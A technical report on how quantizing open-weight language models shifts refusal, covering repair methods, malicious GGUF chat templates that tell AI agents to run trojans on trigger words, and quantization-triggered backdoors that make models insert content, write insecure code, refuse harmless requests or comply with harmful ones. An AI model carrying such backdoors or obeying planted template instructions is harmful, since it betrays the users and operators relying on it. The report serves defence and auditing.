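loss = −log σ(β log[π_Q(y⁺) / π_Q₀(y⁺)] − β log[π_Q(y⁻) / π_Q₀(y⁻)])

The loss falls when the patch makes the original model's reply more likely and the build's old reply less likely. The loss doesn't specifically reward refusal, so with suitable harmless prompts the method might also repair a build that refuses too much. The build would learn to copy the original's mistakes too.

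Training on ordinary conversations lowered the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat from about 42% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the unquantized original. A quantized Gemma-7B repaired the same way had a rate of 10.1%, close to the original's 9.2%. The repaired Llama scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.65 for the original, but it scored 1.7 points lower than the original on AlpacaEval.

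Patching only selected weights mainly saves time. Patching 60% of them took 1.2 GPU-hours and gave almost the same attack success rate as patching all of them, which took 2.1. Patching only 20% gave a rate of 13.9%. On a build made with QLoRA, ordinary preference optimization reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe but took about three times as long. Someone who already has software for preference training may therefore not need Q-resafe.

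The tests didn't cover over-refusal. The main text gives the width of A and B as 2,048, but the appendix gives 128, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose the size of the correction.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* includes a partial independent test of Q-resafe. It used Q-resafe's scores to choose which weights of Llama-3.1-8B to keep at 16 bits, but didn't repeat the training. With 20% of the weights protected, Q-resafe's scores gave a lower attack success rate than the paper's own scores on Do-Not-Answer (3.4% against 4.8%), but a higher one on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests (9.3% against 6.7%). Plain AWQ hadn't raised either rate above the original model's, so this comparison couldn't show whether the scores help to repair a loss of refusal. The main results for all four methods come from their developers.

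### Check the example text before blaming the rounding

*Q-resafe* also measured how the data used during compression affects refusal. It tested three methods that train the model while compressing it: AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA. The training data was either ordinary conversation, examples that encourage obedience without openly harmful content, or openly harmful examples. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat at four bits:

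| Method | Ordinary conversation | Examples encouraging obedience | Openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| 16-bit model, trained on the same data | not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |

Much of the damage came from training rather than rounding. The 16-bit model also lost most of its refusal when trained on the obedience data and about half when trained on the openly harmful data. Using eight bits instead of four barely helped, even though it makes the rounding errors far smaller. With ordinary conversation, QLoRA's rate was 41.7% at eight bits and 42.3% at four.

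The table lacks a 16-bit figure for ordinary conversation, which would have been the most useful one. Without it, we can't tell how much of the drop in refusals during ordinary conversation comes from compression and how much from the extra training. The obedience tests also used a more insistent system prompt, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

Ordinary AWQ and GPTQ use example text only to measure a layer's inputs, so these results don't imply that a harmful passage would damage such builds in the same way. Before repairing a build made with a method that trains on its examples, a developer should check those examples and test a 16-bit model trained on them. If that model has also lost its refusals, a different rounding method won't restore them.

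### Make the original sturdier

A developer who can retrain the original could try to make its refusals less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, do this with a short extra stage after normal safety training. They use *zeroth-order* optimization, which finds a direction for training by trying out small random changes instead of calculating gradients:

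estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

Here f is the safety loss, θ the weights, v a random direction and β the size of the change. Suppose β is 0.01 and the loss is 0.30 after a step along v and 0.26 after a step the other way. The estimated slope along v is (0.30 − 0.26) / 0.02 = 2, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Because the method evaluates only altered copies of the model, it should favour weights that stay safe when changed slightly.

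To save time, Liu and colleagues train only the most sensitive layers. They find these by measuring how much the safety loss rises when they add random noise to each layer in turn, and then when they quantize each layer in turn. They report that a few training steps on the selected layers make safety more robust with modest extra computation.

They also prove that a single step can narrow the gap between the model's average loss after random changes and its loss before them. The proof assumes that normal training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, which real training only approaches. A smaller gap isn't enough by itself, because the gap also shrinks if the model's loss before the changes rises.

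Random noise may also be a poor substitute for rounding, since it hardly changed refusal on average in Kaya's experiments. A model that withstands most random changes could still be vulnerable to the rounding errors in a particular build. Taking quantization into account when choosing layers helps, but each build still needs to be tested. The retrained original also needs to be tested, because its earlier safety results no longer apply.

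### Put a filter in front of the model

A filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model. It doesn't change the weights, so it is an option for someone who can't make a new build. But it uses memory on every device while the model is in use, and it can only add refusals.

In *MOMAT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt filter for quantized models on small devices. An encoder with 0.3 billion weights turns the prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. The filter compares this list with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts, grouped by topic. A detector with about a million weights then estimates how likely the prompt is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the user gets a prepared safe response; otherwise, the prompt goes to the model.

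At 16 bits per weight, the encoder takes up about 0.6 GB. Storing all 223,200 examples in the collection Li and colleagues built, at 16 bits per number, would add 0.46 GB (223,200 × 1,024 × 2 bytes). The total of just over 1 GB is almost a quarter of the size of a 4-bit model with eight billion weights, and more than half the size of one with three billion.

The advertised speed depends on special memory chips that calculate where the data is stored. Comparing 100 prompts with the examples takes about three millionths of a second on these chips, but 15 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. That is 0.15 seconds per prompt, which may be acceptable in a chat application.

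Li and colleagues report that MOMAT matches the best existing defences without adding refusals of harmless requests. Developers would still have to check this on their own application's traffic. The filter uses an English encoder, so there is little reason to expect it to work in Korean. It also screens only the prompt, so it can't stop a harmful reply to a prompt that looked innocent. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the filter.

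### A worked choice: a build that lost 12 points

Suppose a developer has a chat model with eight billion weights and a device with 6 GB free for it. The 4-bit GPTQ build takes up 4.5 GB. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original refuses 280 (70%) and the build refuses 232 (58%). The build complies with 60 prompts that the original refused and refuses 12 that the original complied with, so the 95% interval for the drop in refusal rate runs from 8 to 16 percentage points. An 8-bit build run in the same software behaves like the original, which makes a template error unlikely.

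The 8-bit build would solve the problem but is too big for the device. The developer therefore makes Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M builds from the 16-bit original and tries each on 200 other jailbreak prompts, which is enough to detect another 12-point loss but not to prove that a build is equivalent. Suppose Q4_K_M loses 9 points and Q5_K_M loses 2. If the Q5_K_M file fits on the device, the developer runs the full test on it. The work before that test takes less than an hour of computing.

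If both had failed, the next step would be to train the build with Q-resafe or ordinary preference optimization, using the original model to supply the better replies. The trained build should stay close to 4.5 GB. Critical Weight Protection wouldn't fit, because protecting even 20% of the weights brings the average to 6.4 bits per weight, or 6.4 GB in total. Alignment-aware quantization would be less certain to work, because it was tested on builds with 4-bit activations and mostly with a multiple-choice test.

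A filter of about 1 GB would fit beside the GPTQ build, but for most applications a better build is preferable. The GPTQ build complies with 42% of the jailbreak prompts, so the filter would only have to catch 29% of the prompts it complies with to get back to the original's 30%. But if one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt like these, and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, then out of 100,000 requests it would block about 2,000 harmless ones to stop 12 jailbreak attempts that the build would have answered. That could be worth it if the harm is severe enough.

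Any repair produces a new file that needs the full test, including harmless requests and every supported language. The test can't reuse prompts that were used in the repair. Critical Weight Protection, for example, uses AdvBench to score the weights, so the retest would need a different set of plain harmful requests. The developer can still use the 400 jailbreak prompts to test the Q5_K_M build because those prompts weren't used to choose it.

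If that build again loses 2 points, with 17% of labels changing, its 90% interval on 400 prompts will run from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so it will narrowly fail a test with a 5-point margin. About 510 prompts would be enough for it to pass if the loss stayed at 2 points, so the developer should plan for at least that many before starting the retest.

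## Checking models and compressed copies made by others

People who use compressed models often have to trust somebody else's work. If a stranger compresses a well-known developer's model, the user has to trust the compression. If the model itself comes from a stranger, compressing it at home doesn't help, because the weights may already have a problem. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the user may not know whether it has been compressed.

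### A trusted model that somebody else compressed

A matching SHA-256 hash shows that two files are identical, and a digital signature also shows who published the file. Neither shows that a compressed model is a faithful copy of the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who tampers with a model while compressing it can still sign the result.

A full build record would let another person repeat the compression and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai looked for such records in the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the 198 that contained model files had a complete record. The original weights and any example data were available for up to 148, and 19 listed the llama.cpp version, but none included the full compiler settings.

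Those settings matter because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which slightly changes the rounding and can lead llama.cpp to choose different scales. Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files using only what four model pages disclosed. They reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs, when they also matched the compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model. They still needed the publisher's *importance matrix*, a file of measurements from example text that llama.cpp uses to give more weight to the rounding errors that matter most. When they recalculated one from the same text, 141 of the build's 335 tensors (its blocks of weights) differed.

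A failed match is therefore poor evidence of tampering. A near match doesn't rule tampering out either, because small changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights could be mistaken for the differences between untampered builds. In one test, a targeted edit changed the model's next word without standing out on any of Liu and Tsai's statistical measures.

A build may not work even if it exactly matches one made independently from the original weights. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran 305 builds from Ollama's official library on 164 programming tasks. Seven builds solved at most six tasks each, although higher-precision builds of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights, and all five matched the library's files tensor for tensor, so the compression itself had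 caused their failures. At three precision levels, adding an importance matrix raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

Broken builds like these are easy to catch. Patodiya's 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds per build. Of the 66 builds that passed it and were tested further, none turned out to be non-functional. The screen tests programming, so it can't replace a refusal test.

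The format label isn't enough to identify a build. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether models could still define rare words, and found Q4_K_M stable for every build with at least a billion weights except one publisher's copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Anyone who can get the original weights can avoid most of these doubts by making their own build.

### The chat template and other contents of the file

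A GGUF file also contains the chat template, which can add hidden instructions to a conversation. Pillar Security (2025), which sells AI security products, warned that a website can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one. It said the platforms it contacted, including Hugging Face, left vetting to users.

Attackers have since used this method. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a scan of 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 found five malicious ones. In the campaign that the researcher studied most closely, the attackers hid a Windows trojan in the model file and changed the template so that replies began with a command to run it. The model otherwise worked normally. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that in the other three repositories, the template gave AI agents false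 instructions only when the conversation contained certain words. Users downloaded the five models 2,807 times before Hugging Face removed them. Some of the files were clean at first and the attackers changed the template in a later update, so checking only the first version would not have revealed the attack.

A popular repository can still contain malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI model with a data-stealing script. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers probably inflated that number, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Six more repositories had a similar script, and five of them had "GGUF" in their names. A GGUF file runs in llama.cpp without an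 accompanying script, so instructions to run a script are a good reason to stop.

The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. The scale of the problem is hard to judge, because a suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious.

### A model of unknown origin

An attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once it is quantized. *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this for GGUF with three models and nine formats. After quantization, the prepared models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker had chosen into their replies or refused harmless requests. Earlier work had shown the same attack on simpler formats, and GGUF's more complicated rounding didn't prevent it.

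The compressed build can therefore still show the behaviour even if the original model passes its tests. Compressing the model oneself doesn't prevent this, because an untampered tool with ordinary settings is enough to bring out the behaviour. Liu and Tsai's rebuild check can't detect the problem, since rebuilding with an untampered tool reproduces the bad file exactly.

Switching to another tool or format might help, but not reliably. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that changing the quantization method strongly suppressed the hidden behaviour in the M2M100 family of translation models but not in the NLLB family.

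No public report up to the end of November 2026 appears to describe such a model outside research. The malicious repositories found that year used scripts, hidden programs and altered templates instead. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the published code from *Mind the Gap* on a small model and didn't get a working attack, so the method may not be easy to use. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because few users compare a build with its original closely enough to notice an attack.

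### How well the defences held

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared six defences on the same set of models, which had been prepared to change behaviour when quantized. The tests covered four chat models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, three attacks and three behaviours: inserting a company's name, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The effects were far larger than most shifts from ordinary rounding. Without a defence, the models prepared to comply with harmful requests did so 78% to 92% of the time after quantization, up from at most 15% before.

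The table gives the highest attack success rate that remained for any combination of model, attack and behaviour, averaged over three formats. The last column shows a different kind of attack, for which the main comparison includes only four of the defences.

| Defence | Highest remaining rate | Change in MMLU, points | Rate after the different attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
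| Random noise added to the weights | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 | – |
| L²QER-style correction | 60.9% | +1.1 to +3.0 | – |
| ReQOR, small version | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full version | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

QuantGuard left at most 3.8% in every case except the one with Gemma-2-2B, where it left 63.0%. However, both QuantGuard and QVec failed completely against the different attack.

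QVec, from Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, moves each weight W slightly away from its rounded value Q(W) and then quantizes the model again:

W′ = W − α × (Q(W) − W)

Suppose rounding turns a weight of 0.12 into 0.10 and α is 0.3. The new weight is 0.126, which rounds to 0.15 if the levels are still 0.05 apart. Changing the rounding of many weights disrupts the hidden behaviour, but it also increases the rounding error, which may explain the loss of general knowledge. Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3, whereas Yang and colleagues choose it separately for each model. Tuning α might therefore reduce the loss of knowledge.

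ReQOR leaves the rounded weights alone and adds a correction to each layer's output. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model, gives the original and quantized versions of each layer the same inputs, and finds the main patterns in the differences between their outputs. It then restores the original output along those patterns, which P selects:

repaired output = quantized output + P × (original output − quantized output)

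The small version keeps 32 patterns per layer and raises average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, while the full version needs 4.90 GiB. QVec and random noise have lower worst-case rates than ReQOR in the table, but they preserved less general knowledge and failed against the different attack. ReQOR therefore offers a better balance, although its developers ran the comparison. They didn't test it on GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ builds, or against an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to avoid it.

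These defences also assume that the original model behaves well and that the quantization tool can be trusted. Yang and colleagues say that QVec doesn't cover hidden behaviour that is already active at full precision, or quantization tools supplied by an attacker.

Detecting and rejecting a prepared model may be more practical than repairing it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) tested detection on adapters, small sets of extra weights that people add to a model for a particular task. It compared each adapter's behaviour after quantization with its behaviour at full precision, using 100 batches of test prompts for each of 15 combinations of task and quantization method. The prepared adapter failed on every batch in 14 combinations and on 99 batches in the other. Harmless adapters failed on 0% to 4% of batches. However, the test prompts came from the tasks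 that the attack affected, and a tester won't always know which tasks to check.

### Why a test can miss rare behaviour

Testing the build works well when the misbehaviour is common. If a build inserts a company's name into 22% of its replies, 20 ordinary prompts have a 99% chance of producing at least one example. Somebody still has to notice the name, because a refusal test would count a helpful answer containing an advertisement as normal.

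Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If it appears on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 2,220 similar prompts has only a 20% chance of triggering it. If none of the 2,220 prompts triggers it, we can be 95% confident that the rate on such prompts is below about one in 740. That result shows almost nothing about how the model responds to an unusual phrase that isn't in the test, like the words that activated some of the malicious templates.

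Hidden triggers can also be present before quantization, and *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that neither 4-bit nor 8-bit quantization reliably removes them. Testing can't make a model of unknown origin safe for work where one hidden response would do serious harm, such as running commands on a company's computers.

### A service that doesn't give its precision

Someone who rents access to an open-weight model can compare the service's replies with replies from the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question: do two sets of replies come from the same distribution? The user sends the same prompts to both several times at the same temperature, then calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

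MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

A simple measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose this averages 12 for pairs of reference replies, 11 for pairs of the service's replies and 9 for pairs with one reply from each set. Then MMD² = 12 + 11 − 2 × 9 = 5. To see whether chance could explain this, a program shuffles the replies to each prompt between the two sets and recalculates the value 1,000 times. If eight shuffles give 5 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

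The test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, including quantization, with an average of ten replies per prompt. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running four Llama models, and found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Some of the 11 may not have quantized the models, because fine-tuning or watermarking (marking text so that software can recognise it) can also change the replies.

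Later results were weaker for quantization in particular. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power against quantized copies of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the power a useless test would have at the 5% threshold. Differences in serving software also produced false results. A useful control is to run the original in two different programs. If a service differs from the reference no more than the two programs differ from each other, there is little reason to suspect it.

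A dishonest provider could also send only some requests to the compressed copy, or recognise test prompts and send those to the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends a test that needs few queries and doesn't rely on specially constructed ones.

Whether the service refuses properly matters more to most users than how many bits its model's weights use. They can test refusal directly, without knowing the precision. The result applies to the whole service, including any filters, and only to the day of the test.

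### Acceptance checklists

For a trusted developer's model that somebody else compressed:

- Check the publisher's exact name, record the file's hash and turn off automatic updates.
- Don't run any script that comes with the model.
- Compare the template inside the downloaded file with the developer's. GGUF Radar, a free tool, looks for suspicious templates and hidden programs without running the model.
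- Run a few ordinary tasks to catch a broken build, then compare its refusals with the original's.
- If the build fails or its source is unclear, make a new one from the developer's weights.

For a model of unknown origin:

- Use a known developer's model instead if one will do the job.
- Check the files and template as above, and get the quantization tool from its official source.
- Test both the original and the finished build on refusal and on every task the application needs. Read some of the replies for inserted content or insecure code.
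- Reject the model if the build shows new harmful behaviour that the original doesn't. Repeat the test after any change of format or settings.
- Don't rely on a clean test if the model will be able to run commands, spend money or read private data without supervision.

For a hosted service:

- Ask the provider which precision it uses for the weights and the key-value cache, and whether it will announce changes.
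- Run the refusal test through the service, with the application's own system prompt and settings.
- If the weights are public, compare the service's replies with the original's, and run the original in a second program as a control.
- Repeat a short version of the refusal test regularly, with some new prompts each time.
- If the replies differ from the original's, ask the provider why. If refusal has worsened, change provider or run the model independently.

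## Releasing compressed open-weight models

Downloaders would have less to check if the people who release models reported how compression changed refusal in each file. The developer who trained the model, the person who publishes a conversion, or the company that builds a product on it could test this, but none of them has everything the test needs.

### What each party can know and do

| | Knows | Usually doesn't know | Can change |
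|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model learned to refuse, and how the original did on private test prompts | Which tools, settings and system prompts other people will use | The training and the official builds |
| Publisher of a conversion | The exact file, tool version and example text | The developer's private prompts, and how people will use the file | The tool and its settings, and whether the file stays online |
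| Company with a product | Its users, languages, system prompt, temperature and cache settings | How the developer trained the model, and sometimes who made the file | The choice of build, any filters, and whether to launch |

It therefore makes sense for the developer to test every build it publishes, for the publisher of a conversion to compare that file with the original under plain conditions, and for the company deploying the model to repeat the comparison with its own settings. The company's test comes closest to what users will experience, but it can't replace the other two, because a company that finds a problem at that stage can do little except pick another build or add a filter.

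A system message may not be enough to stop jailbreaks. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI warns that companies may be less able to stop jailbreaks of these models this way than OpenAI is with o4-mini. When users tried to override the system message, gpt-oss-120b still followed it 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini.

Developers could reduce the testing others need to do by publishing the label for the original model's reply to each prompt in a public test set. Kaya does something similar, releasing the code, the prompt identifiers and every label but withholding the models' replies to harmful prompts. Anyone publishing a compressed version could then rerun the original model on some of the prompts to check that their software gives the same results, and see which labels changed after compression.

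Testing takes the most work for people who publish many builds of each model. Suppose a publisher offers 20 GGUF files. The English test described earlier needs 2,220 replies per build, so 20 builds and the original need 46,620. At the speed of Kadadekar's judge, labelling them would take about 33 hours on a laptop, and generating them would take longer. A hobbyist can't do that for every new model. It is more realistic to ask hobbyists to test their two or three most popular files and mark the rest "refusal not tested".

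Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, make the general case for testing the version that people will run. They define *security drift* as the change in some security property S, such as resistance to jailbreaks:

security drift = |S(original) − S(compressed version)|

They rightly add that compression can improve a property as well as weaken it, but their formula takes the absolute value of the shift, so the result doesn't show which happened. A publisher should report the shift with its sign.

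### Models that developers release at four bits

When a developer releases a model only at four bits, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the developer's tests can apply directly to the file people download. OpenAI stored only the weights of the model's *experts* in MXFP4. Experts are blocks of the network, and only a few of them run for each token.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes its results as the models' "default performance" unless it notes otherwise. OpenAI post-trained the models with 4-bit expert weights, so those results presumably describe the released files. The safety sections don't state the precision, though one added sentence would be enough to do so.

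The safety scores also don't measure over-refusal, because they give the share of replies that are not unsafe, and a needless refusal counts as a pass. On OpenAI's older set of disallowed requests, gpt-oss-120b scored between 96.7% and 100% in every category, but OpenAI says its recent models do too well on this set for it to be informative. On a harder set based on realistic conversations, the model scored 69.2% for non-violent illicit requests. Someone who converts gpt-oss to another format could use these figures as a rough guide to the model's weak spots, but would need OpenAI's prompts to calculate how the conversion changed the scores.

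Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is clearer about precision. Its *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says the company used quantization-aware training to put the expert weights in INT4, a format with evenly spaced 4-bit levels, and ran all its benchmarks at that precision. The capability scores therefore describe the weights that users get. The company's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, also calls the resulting doubling of speed "lossless". That claim is about performance in general and doesn't establish how quantization affected refusals.

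Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion weights. It uses MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, says quantization-aware training began at supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example conversations. If those conversations included refusals, the model learned to refuse with its weights already rounded. That would be a good reason to expect the released model to refuse as its developer intended, but NVIDIA lists the testing data and its labelling method as undisclosed.

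The advantage disappears when somebody converts the file again, even to another 4-bit format. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, for example, converts the expert weights from MXFP4, with one scale for every 32 weights, to INT4, with one scale for every 128.

The two formats allow different values. MXFP4's levels are unevenly spaced and run from −6 to 6 before scaling. An evenly spaced set containing all of them would need steps of 0.5, or 25 levels, but four bits allow only 16. With 15 even levels over the same range, the step is 12 / 14 = 0.857, so MXFP4's separate levels of 1.5 and 2 both round to 1.71. The larger groups add more error because four blocks that each had a suitable scale now share one.

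*Kimi K3 W4AFP8* reports full runs of four accuracy benchmarks, with every score within two standard errors of Moonshot's published result. Many publishers test less than this. The results show that the conversion isn't badly broken, but scores this close don't prove that the two models are equivalent, and Moonshot may have used different software and settings. Accuracy scores also can't show whether the second rounding changed refusal behaviour. For a model that has been rounded twice, the right baseline is the developer's 4-bit file, run in the same program as the conversion if one program can load both.

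### Official compressed versions of larger files

Google releases Gemma at 16 bits and also publishes its own compressed versions. In June 2026, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced 4-bit files for the whole Gemma 4 family in Q4_0, an older and simpler GGUF format than Q4_K_M. It also announced a special format for phones. Google reports that quantization-aware training (QAT) gives higher quality than rounding the finished model. The announcement covers quality, speed and memory, but includes no refusal or other safety results.

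Refusal tests matter most for the phone format. It shrinks the smallest model to about 1 GB by storing some of the parts that generate tokens at two bits, fixing the activation scales in advance, and compressing the key-value cache. Separate studies have found that 2-bit weights and compressed caches can each change refusal considerably. Google trained the model to cope with this compression, which may well prevent such damage, but confirming that requires a refusal test.

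The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) appeared a month later. Its summary of safety tests describes few policy violations at all model sizes and few unjustified refusals, and explains that Google ran the tests without safety filters. That is the right way to test open weights, since a filter on Google's servers wouldn't protect someone running the model at home. But the summary doesn't name a weight format, so users of the 4-bit files can't tell whether these results apply to their model.

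Google states in its developer documentation that models from quantization-aware training "perform nearly identically to their high-precision baselines". It could show whether this holds for refusal by publishing a table that compares the two versions on the same safety prompts. Google already has the prompts, the judges and both sets of weights, so this would take it less work than anyone else.

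Google also publishes the 16-bit weights produced by quantization-aware training, for people who want to make their own conversions. A copy of Google's model card hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, lists them alongside the finished 4-bit files. A publisher can therefore use either these weights or ordinary Gemma 4 as the baseline for testing a conversion. The first comparison measures only the effect of the conversion, while the second also includes any change from the training. If Google's safety tests used ordinary Gemma 4, only the second comparison shows whether their results still hold for the conversion.

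### What other publishers record

Publishers who convert other people's models tend to record how they made the file and how accurate it is. For its conversion of Kimi K3, NVIDIA names the tool and version (modelopt 0.45.0), notes that it used no example text, and explains which weights went into which format. AMD gives the full conversion command in *Kimi K2.5 MXFP4 AttnFP8* and reports accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the GGUF files in *gemma 4 12B it GGUF*, bartowski, an individual publisher, names the llama.cpp release and links to the example text.

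These details help somebody repeat the conversion, but they don't show how the converted model behaves. In its card for a 4-bit version of Kimi K2.5, Intel leaves safety testing to developers, advising them to do it before they deploy an application. The advice is sound, but a small company that follows it will repeat work that Intel could have done once for everybody.

Some publishers only repackage a model that is already quantized. *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)* describes a release that combines the text, image and audio parts of Google's 4-bit model in a single file, together with the chat template. The publisher can compare the weights directly with Google's. If they are identical, repackaging has added no rounding error, and the publisher needs to check only that the template is the same and that the program loads the file correctly.

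Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many people run copies made by third parties. Hugging Face has 177,691 GGUF models, but that number counts repositories rather than users and includes official files. Google's *gemma 3 qat*, a page listing the official 4-bit versions of Gemma 3, shows 2.42k beside the 4B file. This is apparently its recent downloads, but it covers only one official file on one site. Ollama and other programs also distribute models, one person can download a file many times, and a company can serve thousands of people from one download. A site could measure third-party use better by publishing the total downloads of all conversions of a model next to those of the original.

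### If anyone can remove refusal, does an accidental loss matter?

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests or suppress its refusal direction. It is even easier to download a copy that somebody else has already altered. These changes reduce refusals far more than most rounding errors do, as the results for Qwen3-4B without its refusal direction showed. A determined misuser would therefore gain almost nothing by looking for a 4-bit build whose refusal rate happens to have fallen by ten points.

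OpenAI reasoned in a similar way when it decided whether to release gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes an imagined attacker with technical skill, good training software and plenty of computing power. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, and trained it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this copy did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either area. OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

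If a model is acceptable to release under those assumptions, accidentally losing its refusals can't make it much more dangerous in the hands of such an attacker. Careful quantization also won't make a model safe to release if it is too dangerous without its refusals. This argument seems right for deciding whether to publish the weights at all, and the results of a 4-bit refusal test should have little influence on that decision.

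This argument is much weaker for people who don't control the weights, such as users of a company's chatbot, who can't fine-tune it. Someone in a crisis who asks that chatbot about self-harm won't search Hugging Face for an altered model, so the chatbot's response matters. It also matters for a teenager who asks for something dangerous on impulse and would drop the idea after a refusal. These people didn't choose the 4-bit build and probably don't know the product uses one.

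Unintended changes can also affect many people who ask for nothing harmful. Suppose a writing app uses the default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B that Kaya tested and receives a million requests a month. Of these, 2% are harmless requests written as role-play or in some other elaborate way, and 0.1% are harmful jailbreak attempts. If Kaya's shifts held for this traffic, the build would refuse 20,000 × 5.7% = 1,140 more harmless requests each month than the original model and comply with 1,000 × 10.3% = 103 fewer harmful ones. Some companies would accept that trade-off, but they would need to know about it. The 5.7% figure is uncertain, so the true number of extra refusals could be much smaller or larger.

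This argument justifies a day or two of testing before a build reaches thousands of people, especially when switching to a different build is easy, but not a large testing regime for every file. Many 4-bit builds probably change refusal rates by only a few percentage points, and small models may give little useful help with serious harm in any case.

| Decision | Argument that matters more | What follows |
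|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the weights at all | Deliberate removal | Judge the danger as if refusal were already gone |
| Which build to recommend as the default | Unintended change | Choose one that stays close to the original on both harmful and harmless requests |
| Whether to withdraw one faulty build | Unintended change | Withdraw it and offer another, since legitimate users lose little |
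| Whether to forbid conversions by other people | Deliberate removal | A ban would stop careful publishers more than misusers |
| Whether to launch a product with a 4-bit model | Unintended change | Test the product as configured, because its users can't alter the weights and refusal is a real safeguard |

### Does quantizing a model create legal duties?

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model also becomes a provider if the modification is large enough. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

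Ordinary quantization takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on H100 processors to train gpt-oss-120b, so a third would be roughly 700,000 hours. Quantizing a finished model usually takes minutes or hours on one processor. Even with a few hours of further training to repair the compressed model, the total would be far below the threshold.

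This threshold is based on computing power, not behaviour, so a conversion that destroys refusal is classified the same way as one that changes nothing. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary and addresses providers of general-purpose models, so it does not cover most people who upload conversions. A company that puts the model in a product may have separate duties depending on the product's use, such as screening job applicants. The Commission can revise its guidelines, so anyone relying on the threshold should check the current version.

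### A model-card entry for a 4-bit release

A publisher can report a refusal test in about a page. The entry here describes an invented model, Heron-4B-Instruct, with entirely invented results. The intervals come from applying the paired formula given earlier to the number of labels that changed in each direction. Publishers could copy the fields and replace the contents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
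| Build | Heron-4B-Instruct, Q4_K_M GGUF, 4.9 bits per weight, 2.45 GB. The SHA-256 hash is in the file list. |
| Source | The developer's 16-bit release, revision 2. Chat template unchanged. |
| Tool | llama.cpp release b9496, compiled for x86 with merged multiply-and-add instructions turned off. No importance matrix. |
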